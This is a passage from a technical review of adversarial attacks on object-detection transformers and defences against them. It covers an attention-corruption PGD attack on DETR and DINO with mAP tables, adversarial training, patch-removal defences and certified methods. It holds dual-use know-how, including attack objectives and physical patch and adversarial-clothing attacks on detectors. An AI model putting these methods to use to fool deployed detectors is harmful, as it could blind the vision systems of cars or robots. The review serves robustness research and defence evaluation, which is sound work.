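The attack first runs the detector on the clean image and keeps detections with confidence above 0.5. Every grid cell inside one of their boxes becomes an object cell. In the photograph of the dog and the bicycle, a box 240 pixels high and 205 wide contains the centres of about 48 of the 800 cells. Each of these cells has a row of 800 scores in each of an encoder layer's eight heads, one for every cell it could attend to. The attack therefore works on about 307,000 scores in an encoder layer for this box.

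From each clean row $Z_t$ the attack computes a corrupted row $Z^{\star}_t$, which stays fixed from then on. It then looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that brings the actual scores close to the corrupted ones, by lowering

$$\mathcal L(\delta) = \frac{1}{n_h\,\lvert\mathcal O\rvert\,S}\sum_{m=1}^{n_h}\sum_{t\in\mathcal O}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big(Z^{(m)}_{ts}(x+\delta) - Z^{\star(m)}_{ts}\Big)^2 .$$

Here $n_h$ is the number of heads, $\mathcal O$ the set of object cells and $S$ the number of cells in the grid. The search is ordinary PGD with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The gradient runs from the scores back through the earlier encoder layers and the backbone to the pixels.

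The attack doesn't use the detector's output after the first run. It needs no true labels or matching, so its objective can't jump when a query's target changes from the bicycle to "no object". It works on the attention scores before the softmax because gradients through the attention weights are much weaker.

### Four corrupted targets

Jayasundara and colleagues tested four ways of corrupting a row. Suppose a cell on the dog attends to only three cells, with scores of 3 for another cell on the dog, 1 for a cell on the bicycle and 0 for a cell on the grass. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the cell draws mostly on the other cell on the dog.

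| Target | Scores (dog, bicycle, grass) | Weights after the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 |
| Dispersion | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Re-ranking | 0, 2, 3 | 0.035, 0.260, 0.705 |
| Peak-suppression | 0, 0, 3 | 0.045, 0.045, 0.909 |
| Permutation (one example) | 0, 3, 1 | 0.042, 0.844, 0.114 |

Dispersion sets every score to zero, which spreads the attention evenly. On the full grid, each cell would get a weight of 1/800, and every object cell would receive the same average of all the values, regardless of its position. Re-ranking subtracts each score from the highest one, which reverses their order. Peak-suppression gives the highest score to the cell that had the lowest and sets all the others to the minimum. Permutation shuffles the scores at random, so the row has the same set of weights, but they go to unrelated cells.

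The attack aims for these rows, but ten small steps may not reach them, and the rows produced by different attacks are more alike partway to their targets than at them. Halfway between the clean scores (3, 1, 0) and the re-ranked scores (0, 2, 3), the scores are (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which spread the attention evenly, just as dispersion does. The same holds for any row, since a score and its re-ranked value always add up to the row's maximum. Halfway to the peak-suppression target, the example's weights are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, also much flatter than at the start. Jayasundara and colleagues do not report how close the scores came to their targets, so some of the four attacks may have caused much the same corruption.

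### The version for deformable attention

In deformable attention, a cell's row is much shorter, with one score for each point the cell samples. Jayasundara and colleagues apply the same four operations to these rows. The standard Deformable DETR samples 16 points per head, so dispersion would give each point a weight of 1/16.

Their loss covers only the weights, not the sampling locations, which the patches of Alam and colleagues attack. But an attack aimed only at the weights probably moves the sampling points too, because, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, a single projection of the cell's vector produces both the weights and the offsets that set the locations. In the standard model, the vector has 256 numbers and there are 256 offsets (8 heads × 4 grids × 4 points × 2 coordinates), so every change to the vector moves at least one sampling point unless some of the offset equations are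 redundant. The published results don't include how far the points move.

### What the attack does to DETR and DINO

The next table gives the mAP on COCO's 5,000 validation images after an attack on each target, and that mAP as a share of the clean score. Random noise has the same budget as the attacks, 8/255.

| | DETR-R50 | Share kept | DINO with Swin-L | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.1 | 100% | 56.8 | 100% |
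| Random noise | 39.9 | 94.8% | 56.2 | 98.9% |
| Dispersion | 0.97 | 2.3% | 4.73 | 8.3% |
| Re-ranking | 1.28 | 3.0% | 1.44 | 2.5% |
| Peak-suppression | 2.48 | 5.9% | 1.59 | 2.8% |
| Permutation | 2.58 | 6.1% | 9.22 | 16.2% |

On DETR-R50, every target leaves a lower score than AFOG's 4.1. Jayasundara and colleagues describe the best result as a fourfold reduction compared with AFOG. The difference is smaller when measured by the share of the clean score removed, which is 90% for AFOG and 98% for dispersion. With a quarter of the budget or half the steps, the new attack still leaves DETR-R50 with a lower score than AFOG does with the full budget and number of steps.

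The targets rank differently on DINO, where dispersion is three times less effective than re-ranking by the remaining score. This may be because DINO has already selected which points to read, so equal weights on those points still give a cell information from mostly useful places, whereas equal weights in DETR mix in the whole photograph. Re-ranking gives the most weight to the points that mattered least. Permutation is the weakest target on both models, perhaps because a random shuffle leaves some weight on useful points when there are only a few to choose from. Its score of 9.22 is the only one on this DINO that doesn't beat the general AFOG's 7.3.

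### Which layer to attack

Jayasundara and colleagues ran the dispersion attack on each of DETR-R50's six encoder layers separately, then on all six together.

| Layer attacked | Remaining mAP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 4.61 |
| 3 | 7.36 |
| 4 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 2.57 |
| 6 | 0.97 |
| All six | 1.03 |

They attribute the success on the last layer to its position directly before the decoder. Another possible reason is that an objective placed late in the encoder lets the attack disturb more of the network. To change the scores in layer 6, the attack has to change the vectors that enter it, and these depend on the backbone and the five layers below. This can't be the whole explanation either, since layer 1 is a better target than layers 2 and 3.

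The attention scores in layer 1 depend on the photograph only through the backbone's features, because no attention has yet been applied and the positional encodings are fixed. Attacking these scores is in effect attacking the backbone's features through two linear projections. This attack reduces mAP to 3.60, slightly lower than AFOG does with the full detection loss.

A second test compared attacking the attention scores, before the softmax, with attacking the attention weights, after it. The dispersion loss leaves 0.97 mAP when applied to the scores and 7.96 when applied to the weights. The re-ranking loss leaves 1.28 and 7.45, respectively. Attacking the scores is therefore more effective, which confirms for a bounded perturbation what Lovisotto and colleagues found with patches.

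The better loss also measures attention less closely. In a row with scores of 10, 0 and −10 and the all-zero target of dispersion, the first and last scores contribute equally to the loss, but the last cell has an attention weight of only about two billionths. If the attack raises that cell's score from −10 to 0, the loss falls by half while the first cell keeps more than 99.9% of the attention. Some of the optimisation can therefore change features without redirecting attention. In the examples Jayasundara and colleagues show, the attention maps do flatten within a few steps, so the attack also disperses attention as intended.

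### The comparison with AFOG's vanishing attack

In their test on eight detectors, Jayasundara and colleagues fixed dispersion as the target and compared this attack with the general version of AFOG. They left out AFOG-V, the variant designed to hide every object, although Yahn and colleagues had published scores for both versions on these detectors in the same table. The next table adds the AFOG-V scores. All the attacks use ten steps and a budget of 8/255.

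| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

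Dispersion outperforms the general AFOG on seven of the eight models. Jayasundara and colleagues call the margins significant, which fits the two DETRs and several of the DINOs but not EVA, where the scores differ by 0.64 points.

AFOG-V, however, leaves a lower score than dispersion on all six versions of DINO, with an average of 2.5 against 5.7. The gap is largest on EVA, where dispersion leaves a score almost three times as high. AFOG-F, the variant that makes the detector report nonexistent objects, also beats dispersion on ConvNeXt, InternImage and EVA.

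But AFOG-V isn't the strongest attack on every DINO. On Swin-L, re-ranking leaves the headline figure of 1.44, the lowest of any of these attacks, and peak-suppression leaves 1.59, while AFOG-V leaves 2.4. Re-ranking might do as well on the other five DINOs, but Jayasundara and colleagues report only dispersion results for them.

The result on the two DETRs is more secure. Dispersion leaves them with less than 1 mAP, while every version of AFOG leaves them with at least 4.1. AFOG-V's loss has a strong gradient even on confident detections, so a weak gradient doesn't easily explain why AFOG does less damage.

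### Whether attention is the cause

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness "lies in the attention itself" because four different corruptions all ruin detection, while random noise of the same size does not. They also point out that when AFOG fails on an image, the encoder's attention keeps some of its structure.

Changes to the features themselves could also explain both observations. The attack changes pixels, which changes the backbone's features, and the encoder computes its queries, keys and values from those features. The values in the attacked network therefore change along with the scores, although the paper's diagram of the method, which describes the target rows, shows them unchanged. The residual connections also carry the changed features past the attention in each layer and on towards the decoder. These features could make detection fail even if every attention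 weight were correct, in which case the collapsed attention maps would be a symptom.

Random noise is too weak a control to rule this out, because it barely disturbs the deeper features. A better control would be another optimised perturbation that changes the encoder's features by the same amount but leaves the attention weights roughly unchanged. Ding and colleagues' OSFD, which distorts backbone features without targeting attention, reduced a DETR's detection accuracy almost to zero on other photographs, though it used 200 steps.

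The paper also cites a proof that dot-product attention has no fixed limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Jayasundara and colleagues acknowledge that this proof concerns the worst case over all inputs and does not predict the effect of a small change to a photograph. The proof also doesn't cover the deformable attention in DINO, whose weights don't come from dot products between cells.

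### Evidence from other networks

An earlier paper, *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025), directly compared attacks on attention with attacks on features in general-purpose image encoders that other models build on. One loss makes the attention weights in the last layer overlap as little as possible with the clean ones. The other moves the encoder's output vectors away from their clean values. Neither uses the labels of the final task.

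They tested both on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, with a budget of 8/255. The encoder was DINOv2, which is unrelated to the DINO detector despite the similar name. Segmentation is scored by the average IoU over the classes, so a lower score again means a stronger attack.

| Encoder | Clean | Feature loss | Attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 0.420 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
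| DINOv2, base | 0.450 | 0.044 | 0.010 |

The order was reversed for image classification. On ViT-B/16, with a smaller budget of 2/255, the feature loss succeeded on 97.9% of images and the attention loss on 86.4%. Silva and colleagues explain that tasks that depend on spatial relations suffer more when attention fails. Detection is such a task, so this partly supports Jayasundara and colleagues. But the feature loss alone removed at least 90% of the segmentation score, and the attention loss must have changed the features too.

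Attacks can also work without targeting attention. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) treated the attention weights as constants when computing the gradient, so it ignored the effect of changing them. Images built this way on ViT-B/16 fooled other models 42.5% of the time, compared with 29.9% for images built with the full gradient. The attack worked best when the gradient skipped the attention weights in all twelve layers and worst when it skipped them in none. The weights still change when a model processes the finished image, so some of the harm may pass through them even though the attack didn't target them.

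### What damage to a trained encoder does

An attacker can also damage the network instead of the images. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) set random parts of trained detectors to zero and measured detection on COCO. In DETR's encoder, they zeroed up to half of the query, key and value projections. Zeroing half reduced the generalised IoU of the boxes from 70% to about 31%, and the F1 score for the labels, which combines precision and recall, from 85% to about 56%. These projections were the most sensitive part of DETR that they tested.

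This makes it credible that corrupted attention alone could ruin DETR. It also shows that the small drop in performance Carion and colleagues measured when they trained DETR without encoder layers poorly predicts the damage from attacking a trained model.

Among the deformable models, the same damage to the encoder hurt Deformable DETR about half as much and hardly affected DINO. Removing 30% from any single layer of DINO made almost no difference. If DINO can lose so much of its encoder attention and still detect objects, a drop to 1.44 mAP is harder to attribute to attention alone.

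The comparison is limited, however. Hütten and colleagues did not test damage to the layers that predict sampling offsets and attention weights, so on DINO the damage must have affected mainly the values. They also averaged over 100 random choices of what to remove, and a network can withstand random damage but still be vulnerable to a deliberately chosen change. Their F1 score leaves out detections that match no object, so it isn't comparable to mAP.

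### Restoring the clean attention

Exchanging internal values between a clean and an attacked run, as Lovisotto and colleagues did when they restored a single cell, would test whether the corrupted attention is a cause or a symptom. This method is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying clean values into the corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the correct behaviour, while copying corrupted values into the clean run tests whether that behaviour depended on the clean ones.

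For DETR, one would run the clean photograph and save the attention weights of all six encoder layers, about 31 million numbers. One would then run the attacked photograph and replace its weights with the saved ones, leaving the backbone features, the values and the residual connections as the attack made them. The reverse run would put the attacked weights into the network while it processes the clean photograph. Jayasundara and colleagues' results supply two of the four combinations for DETR-R50:

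| Attention weights | Features and values | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 42.1 |
| Attacked | Attacked | 0.97 |
| Clean | Attacked | Not measured |
| Attacked | Clean | Not measured |

If the third row were near 40 and the fourth near 1, attention would be the cause; if the values were reversed, it would be a symptom of damage elsewhere. If both were low, either kind of corruption would ruin detection on its own, and restoring attention would not protect the model. If both were high, the attack would need both kinds of corruption.

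Partial recovery is likely, so the test needs a scale. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, measures how much of the original answer a patch recovers. The equivalent here would be the share of lost mAP recovered. If restoring the clean weights raised DETR-R50 from 0.97 to 30 mAP, it would recover 71% of the loss. Restoring the clean weights on an image with random noise would be a control. The score should stay near 39.9, and a large drop would mean that mixing two runs itself harms the detector.

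Each layer would also need a separate test. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects. Copying the vector of an extra object into another image changed the count from one to two only in early layers. By the middle layers, copying a different object's vector could change the count. A patch in one layer can therefore have no effect simply because the information has moved. For the attack on layer 6, one would first restore only that layer's object-cell rows, which the loss targets, and then add the other rows and layers.

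Reporting results for labels and boxes separately would also help. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked attention to an object's cells in models that answer questions about images. Blocking it in certain layers sharply reduced accuracy in locating the object but left accuracy in naming it largely unchanged. If detection transformers behave similarly, restoring the attention might correct the boxes but not the labels.

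For DINO, the test should restore the attention weights alone, the sampling points alone and then both, because the same vector determines the weights and the points. If restoring the points helped but restoring the weights did not, the attack would be working much like the patches of Alam and colleagues, even though its loss has no location term.

A simpler test, with no attack, would impose the four targets directly on DETR's last encoder layer while it processes clean photographs, for instance by giving every object cell equal attention weights. If detection still worked with those equal weights, dispersion in that layer could not explain a score of 0.97. Jayasundara and colleagues do not report this test. They leave the reasons for the vulnerability, and how corrupted attention affects the predictions, to future work.

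## Adversarial training and other defences

A defence can work even if nobody knows which part of the detector an attack exploits. Adversarial training, the most thoroughly tested defence, attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) applies it to convolutional detectors and to DN-DETR, a detection transformer that, like DINO, is trained partly on noisy copies of the true boxes.

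### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the loss on a set of images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal L_d(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation attacks the current network, usually with a form of PGD, and the outer minimisation is a normal training step on the attacked image.

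A classifier has one loss for the inner attack to raise, but a detector has a class loss $c_i$ and a box loss $b_i$ for every object $i$, so the designer has to choose which losses the attack should raise.

| Attack | What it raises | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Class attack | $\sum_i c_i$ | Testing |
| Box attack | $\sum_i b_i$ | Testing |
| Plain sum | $\sum_i (c_i + b_i)$ | Training |
| Larger loss (MTD, 2019) | $\sum_i \max(c_i, b_i)$ | Training |
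| Class-weighted sum (CWAT, 2021) | $\sum_i w_i\,(c_i + b_i)$ | Training and testing |

Suppose the dog has a class loss of 0.3 and a box loss of 0.8, and the bicycle has 1.2 and 0.4. The plain sum is 2.7, and the attack tries to increase all four terms. MTD sums only the larger loss for each object, which gives 2.0, so its attack targets only the dog's box and the bicycle's label until the other loss for either object becomes larger. In CWAT, the weight $w_i$ depends on how many objects of that class the image contains, so that many dogs don't outweigh a single bicycle.

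Running the inner attack with ten-step PGD adds ten gradient computations to every parameter update. To reduce this computation, Li, Chen and Hu use FreeAT, which processes each batch of images four times in a row. Each backward pass produces one gradient that updates the parameters and another that updates the perturbation, which carries over to the next pass. They shorten the training schedule to compensate for the repeats, so the total computation is close to that of ordinary training.

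### A defence that fell from 41.5 to 0.7

Before training anything new, Li, Chen and Hu retested three earlier defences. They attacked the VOC photographs with a budget of 8/255 and measured AP50, which is average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The attacker had white-box access to both the detector and its defence.

One of the three defences, AARD (also known as RobustDet), uses a discriminator to classify each image as clean or attacked. The detector then uses convolution weights suited to the result. The original paper reported an AP50 of 41.5 under the class attack.

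Earlier evaluations used PGD steps as large as the whole perturbation budget, which are too coarse to search the allowed range well. Li, Chen and Hu tested AARD using its released code and weights, and changed only the step size, taking 20 steps of 2/255. AARD's score fell to 0.7.

The table gives the AP50 of SSD with each defence.

| Training of SSD | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Class-weighted attack |
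|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| Plain sum | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |

Li, Chen and Hu found that AARD's discriminator works only on large perturbations and that attacks that use several small updates evade it. AARD then presumably processes the attacked image with the weights meant for clean images, which would explain why it does no better than an undefended SSD.

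MTD and CWAT provide some protection, but no more than the plain sum, and all three lower the score on clean images by more than 20 points. The choice of training loss, the main subject of the MTD and CWAT papers, therefore made little difference here.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still repeats the original result that AARD beats MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images. Its own approach is to recognise attacked images by checking whether the outputs of several vision tasks are consistent. Like AARD's discriminator, this check needs testing against an attacker who knows about it and can add consistency between the tasks to the attack's objective.

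### Starting from a robust backbone

All three earlier defences started from a backbone trained only on clean images. Li, Chen and Hu instead start from a ResNet-50 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They then train the whole detector with FreeAT, using a tenth of the usual learning rate for the backbone so that it keeps its robustness.

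On Faster R-CNN, this raised AP50 from 19.0 to 32.2 under the class attack, from 40.3 to 51.8 under the box attack, and from 58.5 to 69.7 on clean images. The next table shows which parts of the recipe matter. SGD and AdamW are standard optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates.

| Starting backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Class attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
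| From a detector trained on clean images | SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Robust | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust | AdamW | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Robust | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

Changing only the backbone accounts for 10 of the 13 points gained under attack. But training with AdamW at the full learning rate leaves the detector barely more robust than one that started from an ordinary backbone. Freezing the whole backbone keeps most of the benefit, so much of the robustness must come from what the backbone learned on ImageNet.

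FreeAT takes less compute than full adversarial training but doesn't seem to produce a less robust detector. It scored 32.2 under the class attack, against 32.4 for full adversarial training with ten-step PGD. This is a little surprising, because FreeAT moves the perturbation in steps as large as the budget, and steps that coarse had made the earlier evaluations too easy. The number of passes per batch affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. With two passes, the detector scored 75.7 on clean images and 25.7 under the class attack.

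More training doesn't replace the robust backbone. With an ordinary one, ten times as much adversarial training brought only a small improvement.

### Results for DN-DETR on COCO

Li, Chen and Hu also trained DN-DETR on COCO, with a budget of 4/255 for both training and testing. This is half the budget used for AFOG and the attention attack in the previous sections, so the scores are not directly comparable. The table gives AP50. ConvNeXt-T is a newer convolutional backbone of about the same size as ResNet-50.

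| Version of DN-DETR | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, ResNet-50 | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial training, ordinary ResNet-50 | 44.8 | 18.4 | 43.6 | 17.5 |
| Adversarial training, robust ResNet-50 | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |
| Adversarial training, robust ConvNeXt-T | 52.0 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 30.9 |
| The same with a deeper backbone and half the encoder layers | 53.0 | 32.8 | 47.8 | 31.7 |

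With the robust ResNet-50, DN-DETR keeps 56% of its clean score under the class attack, while the standard version keeps almost none. However, the robust ResNet-50 lowers the score on clean images by about 13 points, a fifth of the original. A robot or car with this detector would therefore miss or misjudge more objects in everyday use, even without an attack.

The box attack does much less damage to the adversarially trained versions than the class attack. One reason is that it targets only predictions paired with real objects, so it cannot directly create false detections. Another is that AP50 tolerates fairly large shifts, such as 20 pixels sideways for a box 100 pixels wide. Under COCO's usual average over ten thresholds, the box attack lowers DN-DETR with the robust ResNet-50 from 31.8 to 25.0, a 21% loss compared with 11% under AP50. The class attack is still clearly stronger, lowering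 the same average to 16.8.

The robust backbone also helps DN-DETR much less against the box attack than against the class attack. It raises AP50 by 4.3 points on clean images, 9.3 under the class attack and only 0.2 under the box attack.

### Whether the backbone matters more than the head

Li, Chen and Hu conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the detection-specific parts, which in DN-DETR include the encoder and decoder. They compared DN-DETR with Faster R-CNN and FCOS, an anchor-free convolutional detector. All the versions in the next table started from robust backbones. The class attack columns give AP50, and the box attack columns give the average over ten thresholds.

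| Detector | Class attack, ResNet-50 | Class attack, ConvNeXt-T | Box attack, ResNet-50 | Box attack, ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 25.5 | 32.4 | 19.7 | 23.3 |
| FCOS | 25.2 | 31.7 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| DN-DETR | 27.7 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 27.9 |

The conclusion holds under the class attack. The three detectors differ by at most 2.5 points when they share a backbone, while the better backbone adds 4.3 to 6.9 points to each.

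The order reverses under the box attack. Replacing the backbone adds 2.9 to 4.3 points, but detectors with the same backbone differ by more than 7. Their clean scores are within 2 points of one another, so the design of the detection head seems to matter a good deal for keeping boxes in place. Some of this difference could come from the attack, because each detector has its own box loss and some losses may guide an attacker better than others.

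ConvNeXt-T is also a better backbone in general, so comparing it with ResNet-50 doesn't isolate the effect of robustness. Li, Chen and Hu removed the difference in architecture by testing DN-DETR with two versions of ConvNeXt-T from different research groups, which classified 44.4% and 48.8% of ImageNet images correctly under a strong attack. DN-DETR's clean AP50 was almost the same with both (51.6 and 52.0), but its AP50 under the class attack was 28.9 with the less robust version and 32.0 with the more robust one.

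A small disturbance may grow as it passes through a network's layers, so the network should suppress it early. One experiment tested this idea by splitting a ResNet-50 classifier in half and adversarially training only one half. Training the first half gave 38.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 9.9% for the second. The experiment did not include a detector, but its result is consistent with those of attacks such as OSFD, which severely degrades DETR's performance by distorting only the backbone's features.

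The last version of DN-DETR in the COCO table applies the same idea. Li, Chen and Hu added layers to the backbone and cut the transformer encoder from six layers to three, which left the speed unchanged at about 20 images per second. Every score rose by a point or less, and they report no repeated runs.

### Attacks that the training did not include

Adversarial training prepares a detector for the attacks used in training, but other attacks may still succeed. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the recipe of Li, Chen and Hu against attacks that someone could carry out physically. AdvPatch places a printed patch on a person. AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover a person's clothing with an adversarial pattern, which in AdvCaT resembles camouflage. The attacker had full access to each defended detector and optimised the patterns against it.

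Their own method, PBCAT, trains on patches and whole-image noise together. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random position for a patch inside an object's box, for about half of the objects.
2. Divide the patch into 64 small squares and keep the half with the largest gradients.
3. Allow large changes in those squares, up to 32/255 for DN-DETR, and add noise of up to 4/255 to the whole image.
4. Update the detector and the perturbations together, as in FreeAT.

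The table shows DN-DETR's AP50. The first attack places patches on all kinds of objects in COCO, and the others target people.

| Training of DN-DETR | Patches on COCO objects | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Recipe of Li, Chen and Hu | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Training on small whole-image changes also protects detectors quite well against patches, but it gives DN-DETR no protection against adversarial clothing. The same training left Faster R-CNN with an AP50 of 30.5 under AdvTexture and 39.6 under AdvCaT, and FCOS with 30.1 and 17.7. These gaps between detectors are much larger than any Li, Chen and Hu found under the class attack. A robust backbone is evidently not enough here, though Li, Zhu and colleagues do not investigate why DN-DETR does so much worse.

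PBCAT helps DN-DETR a great deal, but under AdvTexture the model still scores far below Faster R-CNN, which reaches 60.2 with the same method. The clothing tests use a computer-generated person placed on 130 background photographs. The study gives no scores for its DN-DETR models on clean images, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown.

An ablation on Faster R-CNN shows why the method combines two kinds of perturbation. Training on square patches alone gave an AP50 of 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly below the undefended detector's 37.3. Adding the whole-image noise raised the AP50 to 72.8.

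Other attacks have not been tested on adversarially trained detection transformers. Jayasundara and colleagues' attack on the encoder's attention uses no detection loss, so training against detection losses may not protect against it. AFOG-V is also untested. It did more damage than the general AFOG to nearly every undefended detector, so DN-DETR's worst-case score may be lower than the 27.7 it keeps under the class attack.

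### Removing patches before detection

Some defences leave the detector unchanged and clean the image first. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine such defences on eleven detectors, using patches designed to hide people. The paper labels one detector "DDETR", a common abbreviation for Deformable DETR, but cites the original DETR for it. Without a defence, this detector has the lowest AP50 of the eleven, 4.56.

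This detector averages 66.9 over the different patches with PAD, which uses a large segmentation model to help find patches. It averages 66.6 with NutNet, which detects regions unlike ordinary image content, and 30.7 with Zmask, the weakest defence. The attacker in these tests had full access to the detector but did not account for the defence.

Li, Zhu and colleagues tested some of the same defences on Faster R-CNN with an attacker who did. The next table compares their AdvPatch results with Zheng and colleagues' averages for Faster R-CNN. The two studies used different patches and images, so only large differences are informative.

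| Defence | AP50, attacker ignores the defence | AP50, attacker targets the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 37.3 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 24.1 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 |
| AD-YOLO | 72.8 | 39.0 |
| SAC | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 |

LGS smooths regions where the pixels vary sharply. Zheng and colleagues explain that an attacker can get around it by making the patch smooth, and in the other study LGS did worse than no defence. Jedi looks for regions of high entropy, meaning dense and irregular detail. A patch without such detail is weaker, so the attacker gains less by avoiding it. The studies disagree about SAC, which Zheng and colleagues found easy to bypass. Against adversarial clothing, none of the ten defences that Li, Zhu and colleagues tested without adversarial training kept an AP50 above 6.0.

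Zheng and colleagues found that PAD held up well against attackers who knew about it. They attribute this to its complex segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. The result is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because an attacker may find a way to approximate the gradients, and AARD also looked robust until someone searched in smaller steps. PAD is also much slower than NutNet, taking about 30 seconds per image compared with 71 milliseconds.

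*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen et al., 2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace suspicious regions of an image. It covers the image with a checkerboard mask and has the model fill in the hidden squares from their surroundings. It then does the same with the opposite squares, which produces a complete new version of the image. Finally, it sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed. It keeps the original pixels in the group that changed little and uses the new ones in the other group, which should contain the adversarial patch.

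Ma and colleagues report that the defence stays robust against an attacker who knows both the detector and the defence. Its overall mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 is 89.3 under attacks that hide objects. It would probably do little against whole-image perturbations, because changing a pixel by a few brightness levels would not make it stand out, and the defence would leave it unchanged.

### Guarantees, and the problem of attention

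A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within some limit can change the result, so it doesn't matter what the attacker knows. For classifiers, the usual method is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and averages the answers. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that such certificates do not yet amount to security, gives the distance within which the answer can't change:

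$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_0) - \Phi^{-1}(p_1)\Big).$$

Here $p_0$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, $p_1$ is an upper bound on the probability of the second most common, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The bounds come from sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_0 = 0.9$ and $p_1 = 0.1$, the distance is 0.32. Changing every colour value in the photograph of the dog and the bicycle by 4/255 moves the image by about 24.6, which is about 77 times as far. This helps to explain why Li, Chen and Hu describe certified methods for detectors as limited to tiny perturbations.

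The averaging is also harder for detectors, because they output a list of boxes instead of one label. Averaging each of DETR's fixed slots separately can mix boxes for different objects, because noise can change which slot reports a given object.

Guarantees against patches are more developed. DetectorGuard separately estimates where objects are and raises an alarm if the detector's boxes don't cover some of them. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it provably protects certain objects against any patch meant to hide them, within its threat model, and reduces clean performance by less than 1%. ObjectSeeker, another certified defence, checks all possible patch positions, so its computation grows exponentially with the number of patches. Zheng and colleagues tested both defences only on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. With one patch per image, their AP50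 was between 68 and 72, while NutNet, which offers no guarantee, reached 86 to 87.

Another defence is to limit the network's sensitivity directly. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs, and the constant of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds SSD so that nearly all its layers have a constant of at most 1. It leaves the box head unconstrained and tests robustness with white-box attacks instead of certifying it. Combined with adversarial training, the method improved mAP by up to 15 points on attacks that the training had not included.

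Lébé and colleagues leave out detection transformers because nobody yet knows how to limit the Lipschitz constant of self-attention in this way. Such a defence may therefore need a different form of attention. Alam and colleagues' patches against deformable attention showed that any redesigned attention would need testing with an attack designed for it, not only with those that worked on the old mechanism.

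### Combining DETR with a convolutional detector

Nazeri and colleagues suggest defending DETR by running it alongside different kinds of detectors, since attacks built on DETR do less damage to Faster R-CNN. They did not build or test such an ensemble.

PGD images crafted against DETR-R50 do less damage to Faster R-CNN than to DETR, but they still cut Faster R-CNN's score on COCO by nearly half. Using it as a second detector would recover some of the objects that DETR loses, but both detectors would miss many others.

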